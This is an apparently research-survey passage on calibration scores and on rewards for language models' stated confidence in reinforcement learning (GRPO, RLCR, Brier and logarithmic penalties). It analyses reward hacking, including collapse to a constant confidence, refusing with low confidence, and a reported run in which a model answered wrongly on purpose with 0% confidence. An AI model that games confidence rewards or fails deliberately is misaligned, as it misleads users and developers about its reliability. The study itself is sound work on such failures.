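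Patching up can still lower the step error, so Qiao and Zhao average it over random subsets of the forecasts. These are approximate expected values of the subsampled step error for the same sequences of 200 days:

| Misreporting strategy | Honest | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 on the coins, then on some certain 1s | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5/8 on the coins, then 100% | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 40% and 60% instead of 20% and 80% | 3.7 | 10 |
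| 50% throughout the binary search | 25 | 4 |
| The same, with noise of up to half a percentage point in the true chances | 6 | 4 |

For independent outcomes, the subsampled step error is truthful up to a constant factor. Independence means that the increasing order of the honest reports is fixed in advance, so adding up their errors in that order gives a random walk. Its largest distance from zero is typically only a little more than its final distance, and both are of order √T. This argument fails for the binary search because the outcomes determine the order, placing all the wet days first.

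### Adding noise to the true probabilities

Computer scientists use smoothed analysis to study how a method performs when small random changes disturb a worst-case input. Qiao and Zhao apply it by drawing each day's true chance from a distribution whose density is at most 1/c, such as a uniform distribution over an interval of width c. The forecaster learns the exact chance before reporting, so the noise does not make its knowledge less accurate.

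Under this assumption, the honest forecaster's subsampled step error is at most a constant times √(log(1/c)) times the lowest achievable error, plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c). The amount of noise has little effect on this bound. For example, reducing c from 0.01 to 0.000001 multiplies the square-root factor by less than two.

Noise helps because the binary search needs increasing precision. By day 200, its steps are smaller than 10⁻⁶⁰. If each chance varies randomly by half a percentage point, that variation determines which days fall below a given cut-off, so wet and dry days mix again. An adversary can still search with larger steps, but after about log₂(1/c) halvings, or seven when c is 0.01, the remaining interval is narrower than the noise. Qiao and Zhao show that an adversary can use those steps to force the √(log(1/c)) factor, so a better proof could not remove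 it.

A forecaster can still lower its U-calibration error by hedging when the chances are noisy. With chances spread around 20% and 80%, the honest forecaster's error can still be of order T^(1/3), while the hedger's remains exponentially small.

The guarantee describes growth rates and is not useful for records of ordinary length. For 10,000 forecasts near 50% and c = 0.01, the explicit bound on the honest forecaster's error is above 100,000, although the error can't exceed 10,000. The table suggests that the gains from misreporting are much smaller than the bound allows, but it covers only a few strategies.

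### Is the noise realistic?

Qiao and Zhao interpret the noise as side information the forecaster receives shortly before reporting. This interpretation fits weather forecasting fairly well. Fresh measurements change the chance of rain by amounts nobody could predict to many decimal places, and nothing in the atmosphere sets tomorrow's chance exactly between two earlier ones.

Taken literally, though, the assumption excludes many ordinary forecasts. With c = 0.01, a day's chance of rain can have at most a 10% probability of being below 0.1%. In a long dry season, the chance of rain is below 0.1% on nearly every day. Safe seats in elections also break the assumption, as do games of chance, where the same exact probability recurs.

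Misreporting is not necessarily worthwhile when the noise assumption fails. The assumption is unnecessary for independent events, and dependent events cause the large gap only if their probabilities respond very precisely to past outcomes. This is unlikely in nature but possible when an opponent sets the odds. Rounding reports to whole percentages would also end the binary search early, though the reports would then depart slightly from the forecaster's exact beliefs. For most real forecasters, then, the noise assumption stands in for the more believable claim that nobody is fine-tuning the probabilities against them.

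Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, randomise the users' decisions instead. Each user rounds the forecast at random to a neighbouring value on a grid, so that the average result equals the forecast, and acts on the rounded value. On a grid of eighths, a forecast of 50.1% becomes 50% more than 99% of the time. The person who made every decision wrongly in the binary search would then make the same decision almost every day.

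Their score, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, limits swap regret, a stricter standard than regret against one fixed action. Swap regret also counts how much better a user could have done by consistently replacing one action with another, such as leaving the umbrella at home whenever the forecast said to carry it. For users who round in this way, swap regret per forecast is at most four times the score, however many actions they can choose from. The step calibration error also limits swap regret, but its bound gets weaker as the number of actions grows. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the stricter standard matters most when users are forecasting an opponent's behaviour, and that its benefit is less obvious for something like the weather.

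Bairaktari and colleagues designed the score to limit regret and to be easy to estimate from a sample, but it does not remove the incentive to misreport. The score is zero exactly when the record is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, where each block contains a coin flip, a certain 0 and a certain 1, the strategic forecaster therefore scores zero, while the honest one usually does not.

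## Rewarding a language model for low calibration error

Developers now train language models to write a confidence next to each answer. How they score those confidences during training affects what the model later reports. Errors and rewards below are averages per answer unless marked as totals.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each practice question several times and states its confidence at the end of each response. A program checks the answers and gives every response a reward. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The most widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the average for the same question. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that, over many rounds, the model concentrates its probability on the responses that earn the highest reward.

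Training can find a gaming strategy without any intention to deceive. If a few responses exploit a flaw in the score, similar responses become more common in the next round. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports runs in which the model drifted into stating extremely low confidence and refusing to answer, which avoided the calibration penalty. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm learns only from confidences the model produces. A strategy that never turns up by chance therefore cannot be reinforced.

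Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that a reward for correctness plus a bounded proper score favours honest reports of confidence. Three other rewards look like measures of calibration but are not proper scores.

### The calibration error of a whole batch

The most direct approach is to make the model's reward the negative of its ECE on a batch of answers. The model could then get a higher reward by always stating its overall accuracy than by reporting its beliefs, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

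ECE also describes the batch as a whole, so it's unclear how much credit each answer deserves. If every response gets the same reward, GRPO subtracts the average and nothing is left to learn from, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove. Their remedy, which they tested on rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's reward. Under ECE, that change depends heavily on the other answers. Suppose a batch already contains ten answers with a confidence of 80%, and the model adds an eleventh at 80%. The errors here are totals:

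| The other ten answers | Bias at 80% | Effect of a right answer | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right | −1 | Error falls by 0.2 | Error rises by 0.8 |
| 9 right | +1 | Error rises by 0.2 | Error falls by 0.8 |

In the second row, the wrong answer improves the score. The model can't see the other answers, so it can't exploit such cases one by one. But it can learn a general habit, such as always giving the same number.

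No published training run appears to have used ECE itself as the reward. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a constraint that prevents training from raising a model's ECE by more than a set amount, but does not test it. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would satisfy this constraint.

Some training runs have used other rewards that depend on the batch. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) sort a batch by confidence and find the lowest threshold at which the answers above it stay within a chosen error rate. Right answers earn more the further their confidence is above the threshold, and wrong answers earn more the further theirs is below it. On mathematics tests, this reward let a user accept answers to 42.4% of questions with at most 5% errors, compared with 0.8% under a Brier-based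 reward.

That reward is meant to rank answers, and reporting honest probabilities does not maximise it. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the threshold reward is highest on average at a confidence of 100%, whatever the threshold. Rodriguez and Rohrbach add rewards for using varied confidences, which counteract this but do not depend on accuracy. If a model that is right 73% of the time spread its confidences evenly from 0 to 1, they would average 0.5, so its ECE would be at least 0.23.

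*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collapse to a constant. A model with 30 billion parameters was trained to state its confidence before reasoning, and rewarded for a small squared gap between that confidence and its success rate on the question. The final model had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.508, barely better than guessing. It was right 82.8% of the time, so always stating 82.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.142, and the model's was 0.143. A model trained with a Brier-based reward had a similar ECE, 0.029, but an AUROC of 0.807.

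The squared gap does not favour a constant confidence, so something else caused this collapse. Finlay and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their own method when confidences varied little between responses to the same question, which left GRPO little to compare. An ECE reward would have done little to reverse the collapse, because the model's calibration error was already close to zero.

### The gap between confidence and correctness

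Sahoo also suggests a penalty for individual answers. The paper's experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference small enough to be due to chance. To protect calibration in such training, Sahoo proposes adding a multiple of

r_cal(p̂, y) = −|p̂ − **1**[y = y*]|

Here p̂ is the probability the model gives to the option it chooses, and the last term is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. Sahoo argues that this would discourage inflated confidence.

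The formula is the absolute difference that failed as a scoring rule at the start, and it fails here for the same reason:

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty, 70% chance of being right | Expected penalty, 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A model that already reports 90% for such an answer would lose reward by lowering its report to 70% and gain reward by raising it. If an answer is more likely wrong than right, the penalty pushes the reported confidence down to 0%. For the 100 questions with chances of 60% and 80%, the best policy is to report 100% every time, which gives an expected ECE of 0.30.

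The training algorithm can give a proper score the same fault. GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose a model makes several forecasts of one event, all close to some number c, and receives a Brier-based reward. If the event happens, a small increase in a forecast raises its reward at a rate of 2(1 − c), and the standard deviation of the group's rewards is also proportional to 2(1 − c). If the event doesn't happen, the increase lowers the reward at a rate of 2c, and the standard deviation is proportional to 2c. The division cancels these factors, so training pushes the forecasts up when the event happens and down with equal strength when it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, upward pushes are more frequent and the forecasts rise on average whatever c is, just as they do under the absolute gap.

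In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived this bias towards overconfidence for the logarithmic score. *AlphaBet* (2026) confirmed the distortion in training runs on event forecasting. Leaving out the division improved the Brier and logarithmic scores without significantly changing accuracy, and most of the improvement was in the calibration part of the score.

### The accuracy of a group of answers

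Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, did train models with an absolute gap, but they replaced correctness with a less noisy target:

target = λ × (share of the group's answers that are right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if not)

reward = −|confidence − target|

The group consists of eight answers to the same question, and λ is normally 1/2. The paper's proof that the best confidence equals the true chance assumes a strictly proper score. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward is not strictly proper.

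On average, an absolute gap is smallest at the median of the target, whereas a squared gap is smallest at its mean. The mean equals the true chance for every λ, but the median usually does not. For a group of eight, these confidences earn the highest expected reward:

| True chance of being right | Own correctness only (λ = 0) | Equal mix (λ = 1/2) | Group accuracy only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
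| 50% | any | 44% to 56% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 94% | 87.5% |

When the true chance is 70%, the expected gap under the equal mix is 0.237 for the honest report, 0.205 for 81% and 0.300 for 100%. The mix reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. Larger groups would correct the last column, because the group's accuracy would be close to the true chance. Under the equal mix, however, the favoured report would move to 85%. Squaring the gap would make honesty optimal in all three columns, and Finlay and colleagues use squares in their simplified version of the method.

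The table assumes that all eight answers are equally likely to be right. Suppose the model notices a slip in one response and gives that answer only a 10% chance, while the other seven have a 70% chance each. With group accuracy alone, the best confidence to report for the flawed answer is 62.5%. Squaring doesn't change this, because 62.5% is also the target's mean. The reward therefore encourages the model to report roughly its average for the question and withhold what it knows about that answer. Under the equal mix, the best report is 31%.

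Finlay and colleagues conclude that group accuracy is a suitable target for confidence stated before reasoning, but that the target for confidence stated afterwards must be the correctness of the answer itself.

### What the training runs found

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They applied the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the stated confidence. These are averages over five tests:

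| Reward for confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier-based, applied to the whole response | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Absolute gap, own correctness only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Absolute gap, equal mix | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Absolute gap, group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The equal mix had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE, but its ECE was only slightly lower than the Brier-based reward's. The same was true for the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average ECEs were 0.135 and 0.140. The difference in accuracy was clearer, at 64.5% against 59.8%, and much of it probably came from applying the two rewards to separate parts of the response. When Ma and colleagues dropped that separation for the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

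The order of the last three rows does not follow from the formulas alone. The reward that should push every confidence to 0 or 1 did about as well on ECE as the Brier-based one. It could have done so without producing honest probabilities, because a model that says only 0% or 100% has an ECE equal to the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Such a model would also score 0.138 if it correctly judged about 86% of its answers. The runs also lasted only about 120 steps and may have ended before the confidences reached the extremes.

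Group accuracy alone, the target that favours the most nearly honest reports, produced the highest ECE of the three. The high error came from the harder tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems that the model mostly solves, this version had the lowest ECE of all, 0.038. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult competition, its ECE was 0.433, nearly all of it from overconfidence, compared with 0.130 for the equal mix. One possible explanation is that the model learned how often it succeeds on typical training questions and applied that estimate to much harder ones, while the other targets trained it to judge each answer individually.

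Ma and colleagues describe the confidences from the equal mix as balanced and continuous, and say that those from the Brier-based reward collapsed towards the extremes. A proper score should not cause this collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed, since it pushes confidences more strongly towards 0 or 1 whenever the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

### Could the sequential strategies arise in training?

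A forecaster can offset past errors only if it gets feedback between forecasts, and the model gets none in the question-answering runs above. The algorithm samples each response independently, and the model sees only the current question. The model can therefore learn to average its beliefs within a batch, but not to offset a particular error.

The model's parameters change between batches and can reflect earlier outcomes. Suppose the reward were the ECE of a running record in which the model had said 70% on 1,000 answers and only 650 were right. Saying 70% for answers with an 80% chance of being right would then reduce the error, and about 500 such reports would make up the shortfall of 50 correct answers. Training would favour these reports, and if it stopped at that point, the model would remain underconfident on those questions.

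This follows only from the formula. In the nearest experiment, Rodriguez and Rohrbach calculated their thresholds from the last 5,000 or 10,000 answers instead of the current batch. The share of mathematics questions on which a user could accept the model's answers with at most 5% errors fell from 42.4% to zero. They attribute the drop to outdated answers from earlier versions of the model. Their reward does not measure calibration error, so the result is not evidence for or against offsetting.

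A different training design would meet all the conditions. The model would answer a series of questions in one conversation, learn after each whether it was right, and receive a single reward based on the ECE of the whole conversation. After giving a wrong answer with 50% confidence, it could lower its ECE by also reporting 50% for an answer it knew to be right. No published run appears to have combined these features.

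Even then, the model would have to discover the strategy by chance, by sometimes stating 50% for a near-certain answer just after a miss. Stating a constant confidence is much easier to discover. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's runs, models trained with Brier-based rewards already used only a few round values, such as 0.8 and 0.9.

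## Adding a Brier penalty to a correctness reward

A reward that adds points for correct answers and subtracts a proper score can make it optimal to report confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper from a group at MIT, uses the Brier score this way in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Errors and rewards below are averages per answer.

Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

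reward = c − (q − c)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong answer earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01, respectively.

### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the first term is worth p on average. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as shown at the start, so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

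An honest model reports q = p and expects p².

| Chance of being right | Honest report | Says 50% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The honest report is the best in every row, and its value rises with the chance of being right. This rise matters because the model also chooses which answer to give. It could avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but that earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. Lu and colleagues' correction for top-answer confidences has the same effect, and their expected error for an honest forecaster contains the same p².

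However, the same gain in accuracy adds more to the expected reward when accuracy is already high. Raising the chance of being right from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. With a reward for correctness alone, each would add 0.10.

### How large the bonus must be

The same approach works with other proper scores if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. Let S(q, 1) be the loss at confidence q when the answer is right and S(q, 0) the loss when it is wrong, and let λ be the bonus. The reward is λc − S(q, c), and an honest model expects

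V(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

The bonus does not depend on the stated confidence, so any proper score makes honesty the best policy whatever the value of λ. For accuracy to pay as well, V must never fall as p rises. A small rise in p changes the probabilities of the two outcomes and also changes the honest report. The change in the report has no first-order effect, because the honest report already minimises the expected loss. What remains is

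slope of V = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The bonus must therefore be at least as large as the greatest value of S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). (The proof in the paper's appendix has some wrong signs, but it reaches the correct condition.)

For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. Its maximum is 1, at p = 0, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. If the bonus were 1/2, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be p² − p/2, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more, because its reward is 0.

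For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough for every p. With a bonus of 1, the honest model's expected reward falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.31 at p = 27%, and stays negative until p reaches about 65%. Below that point, the model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. A bonus of 5 shrinks this range to p below about 2%.

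### What the training runs found

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from two paragraphs. They split the questions into three equal groups and removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with them, and finally its confidence in the answer.

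They tested it on HotpotQA questions that kept both paragraphs and on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
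| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row shows the scores a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence. Its ECE would equal its share of wrong answers, 0.37, and its AUROC would be 0.50. The actual model's confidences were nearly all between 90% and 100%.

The RLCR model could have achieved its ECE of 0.03 by always stating the same confidence, but not its AUROC of 0.69. Its confidences also covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%. But they were only moderately informative, since the model's Brier score was 0.21 and always stating 62.1% would have given 0.235.

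Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On the other six datasets, RLCR's ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. On the training questions, the model earns the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly, but this does not guarantee that its confidence will be as accurate on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

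For mathematics, the group trained the same model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. Averaged over three tests, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward alone. The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. After a short warm-up on 500 sample analyses written by a stronger model, RLCR matched that AUROC and had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%. The warmed-up model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised the accuracy to 49.8%.

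*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the mathematics training and found a larger loss of accuracy. Averaged over six tests, RLCR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 and its accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and the accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. These losses don't contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible policy rather than the one that training reaches. RLCR's weak reward for progress on very hard questions may partly explain the losses, but nobody has tested this.

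The MIT group has since extended the method to several answers per question, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty (Puri, Damani and colleagues, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

### Testing the logarithmic score

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model would exploit the flaw in the logarithmic version. They invented a game with five options whose probabilities change each round. The model sees between zero and five random draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. The prompt also lets it answer −1, which is never correct, with 0% confidence if it is "really unsure".

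| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered −1 with 0% confidence in nearly every round. It was useless, but it had perfect calibration and a perfect Brier score.

The collapse was so complete because honest predictions never reach the 65% threshold. If all sets of five probabilities are equally likely, the chance of seeing the same arm again is only 60% even after five identical draws, so an honest prediction is never worth making under the logarithmic reward. Under the Brier version, an honest prediction after five identical draws has an expected reward of 0.36.

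The same logarithmic reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier penalty. The model must have had a less than 65% chance of answering many of the questions correctly, so it had an incentive to answer them wrongly. The researchers suggest that exploitation depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompts probably mattered too, because the game's prompt included a worthless answer and the matching confidence, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to find that combination itself.

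### One reward for every abstention threshold

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026), proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Equivalently, a wrong answer can lose t/(1 − t) points while an abstention earns nothing, so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

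They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models from late 2025. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Telling the models the penalty was therefore not enough to stop overconfident guessing.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the threshold rule into a reward for stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the system shows the answer to a user with threshold t only if q is at least t. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system shows the answer to a share q of users, which earns c each time, and abstains for the rest, which earns t. The average is

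qc + ∫ t dt from q to 1 = qc + (1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 + (1/2)[c − (q − c)²]

The last step uses c² = c. The expression in square brackets is the RLCR reward, and halving it and adding a constant does not change which report is best. The Brier penalty therefore follows from treating all thresholds as equally likely, provided the scores are scaled this way. Averaging the version with penalties of t/(1 − t) also gives a proper score, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

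A different mixture of thresholds gives a different proper score. Wu and colleagues also tried one that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic score with confidences clipped between ε and 1 − ε. Clipping bounds the loss, and the average over thresholds automatically includes a bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε), the smallest that meets the condition above. For ε = 1%, the bonus is 4.6 on the scale of the logarithmic loss.

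Training with only one threshold calibrates the model much less well. When Damani and colleagues rewarded abstention with 0.5 and then asked the model for its confidences, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. A single threshold trains the model to separate chances of being correct above 50% from those below, but not to distinguish 60% from 90%.

One could instead tell the model a different threshold with each training question and let it decide whether to answer. This failed when Wu and colleagues tried it on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, even when errors carried no penalty. They attributed this to the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

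*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division of each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, the division turns their rewards into +1 and −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The threshold affects the result only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

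He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. Their 4-billion-parameter model then responded to the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% target, it still answered too many questions to reach that accuracy.

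### How training can defeat a proper reward

The same division causes the bias towards overconfidence described earlier, even when the reward is a proper score. Bereket and Leskovec showed this in an artificial task with 20 categories of event, each with its own random chance of a positive outcome. A very simple model, rewarded with the logarithmic score, learned to report a probability between 1% and 99% for each category.

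With the division, the model ended up outputting 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its ECE was 0.24, as expected from this pattern, because events in the upper categories happen about 75% of the time on average, 24 percentage points less than the model's forecast. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which also do not divide by the standard deviation, gave errors below 0.01 too.

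The effect was just as strong in a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect human cells in the laboratory. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and at most 0.04 without it. Accuracy was 67% to 68% either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The RLCR runs at MIT left out the division, which may be one reason they worked. The bias should also be weaker in question answering than in forecasting. All forecasts of one event share the same outcome, but a group of answers to one question often includes both right and wrong ones. Dividing all their rewards by the same number favours neither.

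Even without this bias, a model can learn only from the confidences it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before this kind of training, three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their confidences clustered at the same few high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

The paper shows why a proper reward corrects this slowly. If the model states a particular confidence with probability π, the training signal for that value is

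π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward)

Suppose a model's answers have a 60% chance of being right, and it states 95% confidence on 98% of occasions and 60% on the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.3625 for saying 95% and 0.24 for saying 60%. The training signal in favour of the honest value is the product of the two values' frequencies and the difference in penalties, 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1225, or about 0.0024. If the model used the two values equally often, the signal would be 0.031, about thirteen times as strong. When the model says 60% only 2% of the time, there is also an 85% chance that no response in a group of eight says it, which leaves the algorithm no honest value to reinforce.

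RLCR training on Qwen3-8B showed signs of this. ECE fell during training, but the model still used few different confidence values for each question, and its AUROC did not rise. The final model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had learned to be less confident overall without adjusting enough for each question's difficulty. The failure was only partial, since its average AUROC over eight mathematics tests was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training.

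The paper's remedy leaves the reward alone and changes the starting point. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers attached new confidences to the model's own responses and trained it on them. The model learned to state the new confidence after every response, but it learned to imitate the reasoning and answer only where the answer was right. Each new confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response, and they chose examples so that every value appeared equally often. The same RLCR training then gave these results:

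| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| RLCR after the new starting point | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

Accuracy also rose by just under two percentage points in both groups of tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a wider range of confidences, because the preparatory training also taught the model which questions it tends to get right. But both rows used the same reward, which favoured honest reports. The errors were therefore higher in the first row because the model hadn't finished learning to report honestly, not because of the incentive.

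## Reward schemes under which models answer wrongly on purpose

A language model can avoid any penalty on its confidence by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The model trained with a logarithmic penalty did this in the game with five options. If the reward for being right is too small, training can therefore teach a model to fail on purpose, in the sense that the failing responses receive more reward and become more common. Rewards and errors below are averages per answer.

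The problem is older than language models. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may give employees a reason to sabotage the release, and they identify which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such actions. Tan and colleagues studied the language-model version, which they call confidence reward hacking, and *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns of the same "calibrated but wrong" shortcut. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds a reward for accuracy so that a model cannot earn the confidence reward by settling on one wrong answer.

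### Three conditions and a theorem

Tan and colleagues let the reward depend on confidence in any way. A right answer with confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). If the answer has a chance p of being right, stating c earns p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) on average, and an honest model expects

V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p)

They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
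- For every p, stating c = p earns the highest expected reward.
- V(p) never falls as p rises, so a better answer never earns less.

The first condition follows from the second. For the second to hold, the slope of the expected reward must be zero at c = p, which forces the two curves to change together:

f′(c) = (1 − c)·s(c) and g′(c) = −c·s(c)

Here s(c) is a nonnegative function that equals 2 everywhere for the Brier penalty and 0 everywhere for a reward that ignores confidence.

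These equations also simplify the third condition, because they make the slope of V equal to f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, that difference is smallest at p = 0. By the theorem, a scheme is therefore non-hackable exactly when its curves have the form above and f(0) ≥ g(0), meaning that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one when both are given with the lowest confidence. The bonus condition for RLCR is the special case in which the extra reward for a right answer is the same at every confidence.

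Tan and colleagues also prove that every non-hackable scheme is a mixture of the abstention thresholds described earlier, plus a fixed bonus for right answers that may be zero. (A constant added to all rewards makes no difference.)

RLCR only just passes, since right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that this tie may make training sensitive to the data, and tries weighting the Brier penalty by 1/3. A right answer then gets at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.07, compared with 0.01 under RLCR.

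### When giving up pays

Doubling the Brier penalty violates the condition, because a right answer given with 0% confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a model tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p(2p − 1). This exceeds the 0 it can get by answering wrongly on purpose only when p is above 50%, the same threshold as with the halved bonus considered earlier. For a logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1, the threshold is again about 65%.

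| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
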